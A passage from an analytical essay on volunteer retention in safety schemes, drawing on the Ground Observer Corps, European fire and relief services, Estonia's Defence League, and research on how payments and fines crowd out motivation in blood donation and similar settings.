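### Recruits and the news from Korea

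The Air Force planned about 8,000 posts, mostly near the coasts and the Great Lakes. On 1 July 1950, after an intensive publicity campaign, only 402 had observers. The Korean War had begun a few days earlier. By the end of the year, 61 per cent of posts in the eastern region and 52 per cent in the western region had full crews. But western commanders noticed that interest fell whenever the news from Korea improved.

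The western figure may be partly due to a smaller target. The region cut its planned posts from 2,900 to just over 1,600, partly because thinly populated areas had too few volunteers and telephones. If the cut came before the count, 52 per cent is about 830 posts, or only 29 per cent of the original plan.

Distance also made the danger seem remote. Few people in the Midwest believed that bombers would attack them, so recruiters warned that an enemy might use biological weapons against crops and livestock. Recruitment there remained difficult.

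### Why observers left

Many observers had nothing to report. One post in the central region kept watch from July 1952 to the end of the year without seeing any aircraft. The Air Defense Command later let commanders in such areas accept reports of every type of aircraft, instead of only those with more than one engine. This gave observers something to do but produced more reports of harmless flights.

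The work could be uncomfortable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ground Observer Corps* (2006) describes a post in Hinsdale, Illinois, that was little more than a roofless plywood pen, about six feet square, with a telephone. Other posts were in private homes, which were unsuitable for round-the-clock shifts. Some filter centres lacked parking or toilets, or were in neighbourhoods where women disliked arriving and leaving. Finding new buildings was slow because the government had to advertise for bids.

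Even small debts caused trouble. A post in Gilroy, California, had a $6 bill for installing its telephone and a monthly bill of $7. The paperwork passed through 13 sets of hands in six months, but nobody paid the bills. In some places the telephone company took the phones away.

Other observers left because they could not tell whether they had done any good. Volan reports that some volunteers in the central region resigned after every exercise when nobody told them the results. Many asked how their reports fitted into the wider defence, and officers sometimes refused to answer for security reasons. Officers in the region thought apathy was closely related to how little the volunteers knew.

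The Air Force's own publicity made matters worse by boasting that American fighters would destroy vast numbers of enemy bombers, which suggested that civilian observers were unnecessary. The historian David Krugler, in a review of Kenton Clymer's research on the Corps, quotes one observer who quit because "the war ended and there was no necessity for the lookout". Another blamed "doubletalk by Administration leaders". In a December 1952 statement, President Truman acknowledged that people had frequently asked why the country needed the Corps (Truman Library, 1952).

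### Exercises and resident airmen

Exercises could attract volunteers. In early November 1950, the eastern posts had less than 14 per cent of the observers they needed. The region held its first exercise on 4 and 5 November, partly to encourage existing volunteers and recruit new ones. During the exercise, many posts were empty, and some calls took so long to get through that the reports were useless. But it aroused local interest, and the number of recruits more than doubled.

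The exercise may not explain all of the increase, since China was entering the Korean War at about the same time. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Doubling 14 per cent gives 28 per cent, yet the same region reported full crews at 61 per cent of its posts by the end of December. Either recruitment rose much further in a few weeks, or officials defined a full crew loosely.

Volunteers needed aircraft to spot during exercises, but the Air Defense Command had great difficulty borrowing bombers from the Strategic Air Command and often had to use its own fighters. In a large test in 1955, the fighters flew too high for the observers to see. The western region did better with small exercises, limited to areas the available aircraft could cover, and invited a civilian flying organisation to provide extra flights. Volan says this improved both efficiency and morale.

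Personal contact seems to have helped too. Travelling military teams had trained the observers, but remote posts complained of neglect. From 1953 the Command tried stationing airmen near the posts, with each airman eventually responsible for about 30 posts. Officers reported lower costs and higher enrolment in a 1954 test in the Northeast, which they attributed to the good impression the airmen made. Volan gives no figures for the increase, and the officers were running the scheme.

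Most volunteers and their communities paid for their own shelters, often through bake sales or Christmas tree sales. In January 1954 state civil defence directors voted 19 to 13 against asking the federal government to pay. They thought that raising the money gave volunteers a stake in the post, and it would have been hard to compensate those who had already built shelters. Local fundraising suits a shelter better than a telephone bill, which recurs and gives volunteers no sense of achievement when they pay it.

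The Corps also recruited people who were already on watch for another reason. By 1953 it could use 1,300 Forest Service fire towers. Coastguards, bridge attendants, prison guards and ship crews on the Great Lakes also reported aircraft. Their shifts were worthwhile even if no Soviet bombers came. However, the fire towers stood empty in winter, and staffing one through those months would have cost about $20,000.

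### The dispute over the 24-hour watch

At first the Corps was a standby force that met for exercises. In 1951 Project CHARLES, a study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that volunteers knew how ineffective the Corps was and might permanently lose their willingness to support it. The group advised the Air Force either to cut the Corps drastically or to make it work. It thought a continuous watch was not essential if there was enough warning to call the volunteers out.

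Major General Frederic Smith, who commanded the eastern region, went further and proposed a 24-hour watch in a belt 100 to 200 miles deep along the eastern, northern and western borders. He argued partly on military grounds, since a bomber could fly under the radar at the border and climb once inland. He also thought continuous duty would cure apathy. He wrote that the Air Force could overcome it only by "clearly demonstrating that we are sincere" about needing the Corps, and that the public would dismiss anything less as unimportant.

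The Air Force announced the watch, Operation Skywatch, in April 1952 and planned to start it in May. The state civil defence directors, responsible for recruiting the volunteers, objected. They had understood that the Corps would remain on standby, and the Air Force had not consulted them. They also feared that a continuous watch with no declared emergency would use up the volunteers' goodwill. The Secretary of Defense postponed the watch two days before it was due to begin.

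At a conference in June, the head of federal civil defence said that less than half the public thought war was likely, and blamed the Air Force's boasts. New Jersey's director said that if anyone had to persuade people to get up in the morning and watch for aircraft, it should be the Air Force. Two thirds of the directors eventually agreed to start on 14 July. In September, Washington State and Oregon stopped recruiting for the Corps because Washington's attorney general had ruled that the state could not spend money on a federal task. But recruitment in both states stayed above average, as local people and Air Force staff carried on without the state governments.

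The number of posts rose in July and August, but the Command recognised that this was a poor test of Smith's idea because students were free and the weather was good. Many people dropped out when winter came, and the number of active posts then declined steadily. Volan concludes that round-the-clock duty hurt recruitment, and the Command mainly blamed night shifts and bad weather. In the central region in 1953, recruitment was somewhat better in standby areas than in areas with a continuous watch. This is the opposite of what Smith predicted, though the areas also differed in other ways.

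### Enrolled and active strength

Enrolment in the 24-hour watch rose from 150,000 when the watch began to 355,000 by the beginning of 1954, while the number of active posts fell. The Command considered only about 100,000 of the 355,000 volunteers active.

Inactive members made the work much harder for the volunteers who still turned up, and gave them another reason to leave. The Command had asked for 8,483 posts on 24-hour duty. Leaving aside the filter centres, 355,000 volunteers could have kept one person at every post by giving about four hours a week each. With 100,000 volunteers, each would have had to give 14 hours.

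| What the Air Force measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Enrolled in the 24-hour watch, early 1954 | 355,000 |
| Active in it | About 100,000 |
| Posts with observers per 1,000 square miles in the best region, 1954 | 7.1 (the goal was 16) |
| Posts along the route that reported a test bomber, 1952 | 50 per cent |
| Posts in areas where the Air Force had to identify aircraft, 1956 | 21 per cent |

Even "active" can be loosely defined. In September 1956 the Command's records listed some 350,000 active volunteers, but only 889 of the Corps's roughly 17,700 posts were on 24-hour duty. An organiser should decide in advance what counts as active, such as having worked a shift in the past month. Surprise visits are also useful, because posts may be reported as occupied when they are empty. Analysts of the 1954 exercise found strong evidence that this had happened.

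Turnover should be counted separately from enrolment. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the number of people who served during the Cold War at more than 800,000, but enrolment peaked at about 388,000, so more than half of those who served were not members when the Corps was at its largest.

The test bomber in the table was a B-29 that flew from coast to coast and back at about 1,000 feet. Whether a 50 per cent reporting rate is adequate depends on how the reports combine. One report is enough to show that an aircraft is there, as with a best-shot good. But a filter centre needed at least two reports to work out its course and speed, which makes tracking more like a threshold good. If each post has an even chance of reporting the bomber, and one post's failure does not make another's more likely, the chances are as follows.

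| Posts on the bomber's route | At least one reports it | At least two report it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 3 | 88 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 4 | 94 per cent | 69 per cent |

If absences cut each post's chance of reporting a bomber to 25 per cent, four posts would still detect it 68 per cent of the time, but they would track it, which takes at least two reports, only 26 per cent of the time. In practice a cold night would empty several neighbouring posts at once, so the real figures would be worse. The Air Force found that tracking was the weak point. In a 1956 study, most of the observers' "tracks" consisted of a single report.

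### Whether the observers were wrong to leave

Observers who left when the Korean War ended in July 1953 misjudged the danger. News of a Soviet thermonuclear explosion came the next month, and as late as 1957 the Air Force expected ordinary bombers to remain the main threat to the United States until the mid-1960s.

Even volunteers who believed in the danger could not justify a night shift unless their reports were useful to somebody, and often the reports were not. The Air Force had given up trying to identify every aircraft in the crowded skies of the Northeast, so military controllers there had no duty to act on the reports that filter centres passed on. In late 1953 the western commander called the Corps useless in peacetime because it flooded him with reports of obviously friendly aircraft. The 1956 study found that control centres used few of the reports they received, even where they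 had to identify aircraft.

In February 1957 the Air Force asked its air division commanders whether they needed the Corps to supplement their radar. Five said yes, seven said no, and seven said only in an emergency. Some earlier evidence favoured the Corps. The conclusion of the 1954 national test was that observers could make a substantial contribution by spotting low-flying attackers. When bombers playing the enemy flew over Canada in 1955, Canada's own observer corps gave the first warning, about three hours before more sophisticated sources did, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

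An observer in the Northeast who would rather have slept was therefore probably right to leave, at least once they had practiced enough to know the job. An observer near a quiet stretch of the northern border had a better reason to stay, because radar was weak there and the Air Force did try to identify aircraft. But boredom was also worst at the quiet posts, and the volunteers had no way of knowing which reports anyone used.

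Senior officers knew that nobody was using the volunteers' information. In October 1955 the commander in the Southeast wrote that good faith required that "no volunteer be asked to perform duties which have no useful result". Three months later, the officer in charge of the Corps at Air Force headquarters warned that recruitment would suffer badly if volunteers found out that their information was not being used. He urged the Air Force to delay extending the watch until the system was ready to use it, but the Air Force went ahead.

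The Air Force had another reason to keep the Corps going. In 1956 the new eastern commander, Major General Norris Harbold, wrote that the goodwill and recruits the Corps won for the Air Force might be worth more than its official mission. According to Krugler's summary, Clymer concludes that the Air Force saw the Corps mainly as a public relations tool. This would explain why the Air Force kept asking for more volunteers (another million in 1954) when it could not use the reports it had.

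Volan thinks more people would clearly have volunteered if the Air Force had convinced them it needed them. That is plausible, but the Air Force did not need many of the posts. Smith was right that people judge a scheme by what it asks of them, but he had not made sure that someone would use their reports. An organiser should be able to tell each volunteer what happened to their last report. If nothing usually comes of a post's reports, the organiser should close it or change the task before asking anyone for another night's watch.

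### Closing the Corps

Radar gradually took over the observers' work. By 1957 the Air Force was completing a chain of stations across the Arctic and planning smaller radars to cover low altitudes. Jets flew too high for people to see reliably, and long-range missiles would soon make observers irrelevant. Money was also short, and putting the whole Corps on standby would save $800,000 in communications costs in a year.

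The 24-hour watch ended on 1 January 1958. Some officers thought the volunteers were happy in reserve, but the western commander reported growing indifference and resentment among people who no longer had a purpose. The Corps still had what the Command called a hard core of 280,000 volunteers seven months before it closed on 31 January 1959.

The Air Force was not fully open about its plans. In spring 1956 the Air Defense Command proposed ending all the Corps' activities by mid-1960. The Air Force's chief of staff refused to commit to a date, partly because volunteers might leave if they knew the end was near. That October, the Secretary of the Air Force told state governors that the Corps would be needed as long as there was a threat from the air. Volunteers could reasonably have wanted to know about the proposal before giving up more of their nights. The Air Force could more honestly have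 promised to keep each district's watch going only until its new radar worked. That might have kept people who were willing to serve two more winters but not indefinitely.

### Fire brigades and disaster relief

Volunteer fire brigades also prepare for disasters, but they rarely go long without a call-out. Austria has only six professional brigades, according to Wobrazek, in *Katastrophenhilfe* (2026). About 4,450 volunteer brigades with 340,000 members do the remaining work. In Upper Austria alone, fire crews turned out 46,711 times in 2025, or about 128 times a day. Members who have pulled someone from a car already know what their training is for. Each call-out also tests the equipment and lets the brigade see which members turn up.

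Regular work may be enjoyable as well as useful. In a 2025 survey of Austrian volunteers of all kinds, 93 per cent said that they wanted to help others and 91.5 per cent that they enjoyed the work. Only 16.7 per cent mentioned career advantages. The brigades also run youth groups and competitions, so call-outs are not the only activity that keeps members involved.

Germany's federal disaster relief agency, the Technisches Hilfswerk (THW), relies on about 88,000 volunteers, according to THW's *Weltfrauentag*. They provide skilled technical help in emergencies, from searching for missing people to dealing with hazardous substances. Members of the branch in the town of Quedlinburg gave 35,349 hours in 2025, according to MZ's *35.349 Stunden Einsatz*. They averaged 275 hours each, or more than five hours a week, in a year without any very large disaster.

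The branch's leader said that there had been no time to draw breath, and that many members had given more than 1,000 hours. The branch therefore depends heavily on a few people, which the average doesn't show. If 20 of the roughly 130 members gave 1,000 hours each, the others averaged only about 140. Unlike the Ground Observer Corps, which lost people who had too little to do, a branch like this could lose its most useful members through exhaustion, so it should track how the hours are shared as closely as the total.

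These figures do not prove that regular work keeps volunteers from leaving. Membership totals do not show how long anyone stays, and brigades that have served their villages for generations differ from the Corps in many other ways. A fairer comparison would be to follow recruits who joined similar brigades in the same year and check whether those in busier districts were more likely to be answering calls five years later.

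### A threat next door: Estonia's Defence League

Estonia's Defence League is closer to the Ground Observer Corps, because its main task is to prepare for an attack that may never come. Its members train as part-time soldiers to defend their own districts. But Estonia borders Russia, and its people have watched Russia wage a full-scale war on Ukraine since 2022. *Citizens in Defence* (2026), from the Estonian defence research centre ICDS, puts the League's membership at a record 18,000, with another 7,000 in its women's and youth organisations. Estonia wants the League to grow to 30,000.

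The Estonian Defence League's *General info* page also gives about 18,000 members. A parliamentary adviser quoted in ERR News' *Estonia moves to let citizens of NATO countries serve in national defense roles* counts more than 30,100 in the League and its affiliates together, about 5,000 more than ICDS does. Neither total measures active strength. ICDS notes that members of the Baltic volunteer forces vary in how seriously they take their training requirements, and that rapid growth has worsened shortages of instructors and rifle ranges.

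Russia's invasion of Ukraine still seems to bring recruits to Estonia's Defence League. *Mait Malmsten joins Defence League, hoping to be useful* (Daily Baltic, 2026) describes an actor who joined in 2022 because of the invasion, and a musician who gave the same reason but did not decide to join until early 2026. Malmsten, another actor, joined in the autumn and found that several of his colleagues were already members. Three people are too few to show a trend, but opinion polls also suggest that Estonians' willingness to help defend their country has lasted. *Понад 60% естонців готові долучитись до оборони країни* (Європейська правда, 2026) reports that 62 per cent were willing, the same as in the previous two years. Over the past year, the share who saw a direct threat in Russia's attempts to regain influence in the region had fallen from 62 to 56 per cent.

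Interest in the American Corps dropped with each piece of good news from Korea. Estonia's war news has been worse and much closer to home, which may fully explain the difference. But the League's members also have work to do in the meantime. They help with floods and forest fires, and in 2025 they helped the police guard energy infrastructure while the Baltic states disconnected from the Russian-era grid.

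Estonia now plans to build reserves from people who already do emergency work. Daily Baltic's *Estonia plans crisis reserves for nearly 5,000 volunteers* (2026) reports that the interior ministry wants volunteer rescuers, sea rescuers, bomb-disposal specialists and assistant police officers to sign up for emergencies too big for the regular services, from large fires to war. Joining would be voluntary, and sea rescuers who signed up would keep using their skills on ordinary rescues even if the government never called out the reserve.

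## Choosing what contributors get in return

Few schemes can regularly show members that their work is useful, as sea rescue does, so the organiser has to consider what else to offer. Olson thought that large groups needed selective incentives, such as members-only discounts. But rewards can weaken people's existing reasons for helping, and researchers disagree about how often this happens.

Most of the research is about individuals, and much of it is about giving blood. Blood donors give up time and comfort to protect strangers, as flood wardens do. However, hospitals always need blood, while a flood warden may train for decades without seeing a flood.

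### Six reasons to volunteer

People may do the same voluntary work for quite different reasons. In *Understanding and Assessing the Motivations of Volunteers*, Clary, Snyder and colleagues (1998) developed the Volunteer Functions Inventory, a questionnaire that measures six motives for volunteering. It lists 30 possible reasons, five for each motive. Volunteers rate each reason from 1 (not at all important or accurate) to 7 (extremely important or accurate), and their score for a motive is the average of its five ratings. One statement for the social motive is "Volunteering is an important activity to the people I know best", according to *Association between mental health, psychological characteristics, and motivational functions of volunteerism*, which used the inventory with people helping refugees from the war in Ukraine.

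Clary and colleagues did not ask which motives depend on a belief in danger, but their definitions suggest an answer.

| Motive | What the volunteer wants | What probably happens when the danger seems remote |
|---|---|---|
| Values | To act on concern for other people | Weakens, unless the work also helps someone now |
| Enhancement | To grow and feel better about themselves | Weakens if the work starts to feel pointless |
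| Protective | To feel less guilty or lonely, or escape their troubles | Guilt may fade, but loneliness does not |
| Understanding | To learn, and use skills that would otherwise go unused | Lasts while there is something new to learn |
| Social | To be with friends, or do something friends respect | Lasts while the friends stay |
| Career | To gain experience and contacts | Lasts while employers value the experience |

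Companionship and skills can therefore keep a scheme going through quiet years, as they seem to have done in Britain's Civil Defence Corps. They can also keep people in a scheme that no longer does any good. Many American ground observers stayed on after radar had taken over most of their work. An organiser should check that the work is still worth doing before using friendship to keep members.

### Matching tasks to motives

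If people volunteer for different reasons, an organiser might keep more of them by giving each the kind of task they want. Clary and colleagues tested parts of this idea. In one study, participants rated six recruiting brochures, each appealing to one motive. People with a stronger motive found the matching brochure more persuasive, except for the one that appealed to social motives.

Another study followed 61 older volunteers at a hospital in Indiana. They completed the inventory, and about 16 weeks later they reported what they had got out of the work and rated their satisfaction on a scale from 6 to 42. Those who wanted to feel better about themselves, and did, averaged 40.0. Those who got this benefit without having particularly wanted it averaged 36.9, so matching the benefit to the motive seems to have mattered. For learning it made no difference, as volunteers who learned a lot averaged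 39.8 whether or not learning had been important to them. An organiser might do just as well by making the work interesting for everyone.

In a third study, 369 business students did 40 hours of compulsory community service. Students who had a strong motive and felt that the work had satisfied it were more likely than the rest to say they would still be volunteering five years later, but the researchers did not check whether they were. The rest also included both students who had received the benefit without wanting it and students who had received nothing, so some of the difference may come from having had a good placement.

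Clary and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which concern for others predicted whether volunteers completed their expected period of service. This is a reason to recruit people with that motive, but it doesn't show that matching tasks to motives keeps volunteers. Volunteering Australia's *Understanding Motivations to Volunteer* suggests that whether volunteers stay may depend on whether they feel they are fulfilling their main motives, and notes that researchers do not yet know which features of a task provide which benefits. It also lists the stability of motives over time as an open question. The organiser should therefore ask members what they want when they join and again a year later.

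Organisers can also offer contributors control over their working hours, which may take little to provide. *Motivation of emergency medical services volunteers* reports that many volunteer first responders value a flexible schedule and being able to choose when they are on duty.

### How a reward can backfire

Crowding out happens when payment or compulsion weakens a person's own reasons to contribute. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. When a meeting at the White House ran late, the chairman would suggest resuming on Saturday morning, and nobody objected because they all felt important. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, Saturday meetings almost disappeared. (Perhaps the officials no longer felt that they were making a sacrifice. But chairmen may also have stopped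 suggesting Saturdays once the government had to pay for them.)

Researchers have proposed several explanations for crowding out. Payment may change what the act means, so that a favour to the community becomes a badly paid job. It may also hide generosity. In a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people help partly to show others that they are generous, but once helpers are paid, onlookers can no longer tell whether they came to help or came for the money. People may also resent a reward because they feel that somebody is using it to control them.

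The remedy depends on the explanation. If the problem is hidden generosity, the organiser could let members give the money away. If it is resentment, the organiser could let members decide together how to spend a shared fund.

A small payment might do more harm than a large one. Suppose a volunteer's own reasons for taking a night shift are worth 30 to her and her time is worth 25, so she comes. If the organiser offers her 10 and this reduces the value of her own reasons to 10, the shift is worth only 20 to her and she stays at home. An offer of 20 would bring her back, but the organiser would be paying for a shift that used to be free. A neighbour with no interest in the scheme has no such motivation to lose, and will come for anything above 25. Payment is therefore most dangerous in a scheme whose members are still committed.

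### Paying for blood

The debate began with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which Richard Titmuss compared Britain's unpaid blood donors with the mostly paid donors of the United States. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) describes him as arguing that payment makes people less willing to give blood. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) says that this is a common misreading and that he did not predict a fall in the amount of blood. He argued that paid blood would be less safe, because donors would have a reason to hide illnesses, and that it would cost more because of waste and administration, but his main objection was moral. *A fair exchange*, a paper on compensating kidney donors, repeats the criticism that the United States was collecting more blood per person at the time.

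Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested whether payment reduces the supply of blood donors. They invited 262 students in Gothenburg to take the health exam that new Swedish donors need. They offered one group no money, a second group 50 kronor (about $7) for taking the exam, and a third group the choice of keeping the 50 kronor or giving it to a children's cancer charity.

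| Share who agreed | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, with the charity option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43 per cent | 33 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Women | 52 per cent | 30 per cent | 53 per cent |

The fall among all students could have been due to chance. The fall among women was statistically significant, while about a third of the men agreed in every group. But Mellström and Johannesson had not designed the experiment to compare men and women, and Niza and colleagues note that larger studies did not find the same difference. The charity option is still promising because it is cheap to try. Of the 39 people who agreed when offered it, 29 gave the money to charity.

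Niza and colleagues found seven randomised experiments that offered rewards worth $3 to $15 for giving blood, and could combine the results of five. The odds of giving blood were 22 per cent higher with a reward, but the plausible range ran from 9 per cent lower to 63 per cent higher. They concluded that rewards had no effect, but the range is too wide to rule out a useful increase, although it makes a large fall unlikely.

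Much larger studies suggest that rewards do work. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and included a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more, without raising the share of people who were ineligible to donate. In *Rewarding Volunteers*, people offered gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 were more likely to give blood, and the rewards had no long-term effects, good or bad. The three economists also reviewed other studies of real donations. According to Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?*, 18 of the 19 rewards studied increased donations, and the other, a free cholesterol test, had no effect.

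Macis argues that the earlier warnings came from uncontrolled studies of unrepresentative groups and from hypothetical questions. This explains much of the disagreement but not all of it, because the Gothenburg students were deciding about a real examination. Niza and colleagues were also stricter about which studies they counted.

A substantial part of the increase in the Red Cross results came from donors who left neighbouring drives that offered no reward. Safety volunteers could move in the same way. If one district starts paying its flood wardens and gains 20, but 12 of them used to serve in the next district, the region has gained only eight. An organiser who counts only the paying district's gain would greatly overstate the benefit.

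### Nuclear waste and late parents

Some shared safety work requires a community to accept a burden for everyone else, such as storing nuclear waste. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a waste site near them. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), when the question included compensation, the share who were willing fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent in a survey of 305 residents and from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent in another of 206. The size of the payment made no significant difference. However, these residents were answering a survey, so they gave up no actual money by refusing.

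In two experiments summarised by Mellström and Johannesson, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that small payments could backfire. People answered fewer IQ test questions correctly when they earned a small fee for each correct answer, and Israeli school students collected less for charity when they received a small payment. The experiments also suggested that performance improves again as the payment rises.

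Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known study, *A Fine is a Price* (2000), recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) to parents who were more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. Averaging the study's figures across the centres gives these results.

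| Late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that parents stopped feeling guilty and treated the fine as a reasonable price for extra childcare, roughly what half an hour of babysitting cost. Gneezy and Rustichini also proposed that parents learned from the fine how the centre would respond to lateness. Before, a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would expel the child. Parents inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen, and they remembered this after it ended. The researchers thought a very large fine would probably have worked.

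Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* by describing the situation to people in an online survey. Fines reduced how often respondents expected to be late, and moral concerns did not shift as the original explanation would predict. This weakens the case that fines generally backfire. But people may not know how they would behave on a busy afternoon, so the survey cannot settle what happened in Haifa.

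A safety scheme that fines members 50 for missing an inspection risks the same misunderstanding. It should tell members from the start what happens after a second and third missed inspection, so that nobody assumes 50 is the full penalty.

### Whether payment does lasting harm

An organiser who can afford payments for only a year or two needs to know whether members will stop contributing afterwards. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence. It followed 5,019 Swedes from a trial in which a randomly chosen 1,131 could earn 200 kronor (about $24) for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The offer raised the share who took a first dose within 30 days by 4 percentage points. People offered the money were no less likely to take later doses without payment. They were also no less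 likely to give blood, trust vaccine providers or feel a moral duty to get vaccinated, and the study was large enough to rule out even fairly small harms.

The results were less reassuring for people who already distrusted the vaccine. Huynh, Jacinto and Huynh (2025), in *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*, surveyed 513 hesitant adults in Los Angeles County. They asked some whether they would consider a free vaccination, and others whether they would consider one for $500, then $100, $50 and nothing. They estimate that 14 per cent would have considered a free vaccination if nobody had mentioned money, but refused one after hearing the offers. Those who heard about payment were also 9 percentage points more likely to think the vaccine unsafe. The payments were hypothetical, and some people may have refused a free vaccination because it felt like a bad deal after hearing "$500".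 But suspicion is also a plausible reaction, since a volunteer offered unexpectedly high pay to inspect a chemical store might wonder whether it is dangerous.

Payment can also affect how members treat each other. In *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, Fuster and Meier (2010) ran a public goods experiment in which players could penalise free riders. When contributors also received a private reward, players penalised free riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than without the reward. If members' disapproval of free riders already keeps contributions up, paying contributors may therefore gain a scheme nothing.

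### When to pay

Payment makes most sense when the organiser can easily check the work and few people would do it unpaid. It is much riskier when the work depends on honesty. *Wellness testing in blood donation* (2026) warns that donors who come for free health tests may hide facts that would disqualify them. It cites a Brazilian study in which people who gave blood to get an HIV test were less likely than regular donors to disclose risky behaviour.

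Rewards can also distort incident reporting. Members will report trivial near misses if an organiser pays for each one, and they may hide serious incidents if the bonus is for a year without any. It is safer to reward something that doesn't depend on how many incidents are reported, such as attending the monthly review.

The organiser should also work out the cost of each additional contributor. Suppose 40 people would come to a drill unpaid, and offering 20 each raises this to 50. The organiser spends 1,000 to gain ten people, or 100 for each person gained, because the original 40 are paid too. If half the newcomers have left another scheme, the net gain is five people, at 200 each.

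### Expenses, shifts, training, honours and time off

Paying expenses is the safest use of money, because it leaves volunteers no richer and it is still clear that they are giving their time for free. Failing to pay expenses can be very damaging, as the Ground Observer Corps found when nobody paid its telephone bills. Paying expenses may also have helped Britain's Civil Defence Corps recruit, though the Corps raised its training standards at the same time.

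Paying only for unpopular shifts costs much less than paying for every shift. A siren control room with three shifts a day has 21 a week, including seven night shifts. At 60 a shift, paying for the nights alone would cost about 22,000 a year instead of 66,000. Day volunteers may feel that their time has become worthless, so the organiser should ask them before introducing the payments. The organiser could also hire one night worker and leave the volunteers unpaid.

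Training rewards contributors and improves their work. It suits the understanding and career motives, whose strength varies a great deal between groups. The Indiana hospital volunteers, whose average age was 70, rated career reasons only 1.4 out of 7 on average. Students would probably care more about a recognised certificate, but they may leave once they have it, so the organiser can teach skills in stages and open the advanced courses only to members who have served two years.

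Public honours cost little, and Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests that they should avoid one cause of crowding out, because they make generosity easier to see. Niza and colleagues left certificates and badges out of their review, so it provides no evidence about them. A medal for ten years' service has an advantage when the danger seems remote, because members earn it by staying through the quiet years. An honour given to everyone for enrolling will also reward inactive members.

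Paid time off work can be a strong incentive. In Italy, giving blood donors a paid day off led to a 40 per cent rise in annual donations, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*. A day's pay is worth far more than a $15 gift card, so the size of the reward may matter more than its form. Time off also addresses the lack of spare time that kept many people out of Britain's Civil Defence Corps. But somebody has to pay for the day, and a small employer may be reluctant to hire a volunteer who takes many days off.

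### What organisations can get

A company will usually compare the cost of a contribution with what it gets in return, rather than contribute for companionship or recognition as a person might. In the earlier example of ten organisations facing a 20 per cent risk, if nine already pay, the tenth gets back only about 0.33 million of the 1 million it pays. It needs about 0.67 million more in private benefits to make joining worthwhile.

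Access to other members' information could provide this. Suppose each member's test results are worth 80,000 to every other member, and only contributors can see them. The tenth organisation gains 720,000 from the other nine, which brings the total value of joining to about 1.05 million. But if one member leaves, each of the remaining nine gains only 640,000 from the other eight. Staying is now worth about 0.98 million, slightly less than it costs, so they all have a reason to leave. An organiser who relies on shared information needs enough members for the arrangement to survive several departures.

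Withholding information from non-contributors can also defeat the scheme's purpose, because an outsider who never hears about a faulty valve may cause the disaster the scheme is meant to prevent. The organiser can publish every urgent warning and reserve the detailed data, comparisons between members and technical help for contributors.

Lower insurance premiums work best when one insurer covers many of the organisations at risk. If a single insurer covered all ten, the tenth contribution would save it about 3.3 million in expected claims, so it could refund the whole 1 million contribution and still save money. An insurer covering only one of the ten would save 0.33 million and could not afford the refund. Mutual insurance between nuclear operators comes closer to the single-insurer arrangement. As with bonuses, members will report less if premiums rise with every reported incident, so the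 discount should depend on completed inspections. Legal protection for those who report may matter just as much to a company that fears being sued.

A reputation for safety is useful to companies whose customers, investors or recruits care about it. It is a weak incentive when the public thinks the danger is remote, and it may discourage reporting, since the member that reports its faults most honestly can look the most dangerous. The organiser should publish who has completed the agreed work, not how many faults each member found. A member that stops contributing should lose the right to display the scheme's badge.

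Influence over standards is valuable even if no disaster happens, because companies have to follow the standards anyway. A manufacturer that helps write a testing method can make sure it is practical and prepare for it early. But the manufacturer can also steer the method to favour its own products or make compliance needlessly expensive for smaller rivals. Contributors should therefore help draft the standard, but people with no stake in the result should have a vote on it.

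### Findings that do not carry over to organisations

None of the payment experiments described here tested a company. The six motives are those of individuals, and a board can approve a safety budget without feeling any of them. Crowding out is probably a smaller danger for a company, which is used to being paid for what it does. But the engineers who write the reports may have strong personal reasons for doing so. If their employer starts to pay them for each report, the results from the Haifa parents and the Gothenburg students become relevant to them.

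Some of the other problems should affect companies at least as much as individuals. A firm can easily treat a fine as a price, because it routinely compares costs. It can also move its contribution to whichever scheme offers the best return, as blood donors did. And a firm offered a large contract or discount has more to gain by hiding a fault than a donor offered a gift card.

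## Running an incident-sharing scheme between organisations

Some of the most useful information organisations could share is about their own failures, but a discount or a badge may not be enough to make them share it. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain ridge. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

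### Why organisations keep incidents to themselves

A company that reports an incident pays for the staff time and legal review. The report may also lead customers to leave, victims to sue and regulators to investigate. The lesson mostly helps other organisations, including competitors. Even warning another company can carry legal risk. AEI's *Restoring America's Cyber Shield*, which argues for legal protection, gives the example of JPMorgan Chase warning Bank of America about an attack. Without an exemption, laws against price-fixing could impede such a warning.

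Reporting an incident usually does little to reduce an organisation's own risk, so free riding is even more tempting than in the earlier example of the ten organisations, where every contributor also protected itself.

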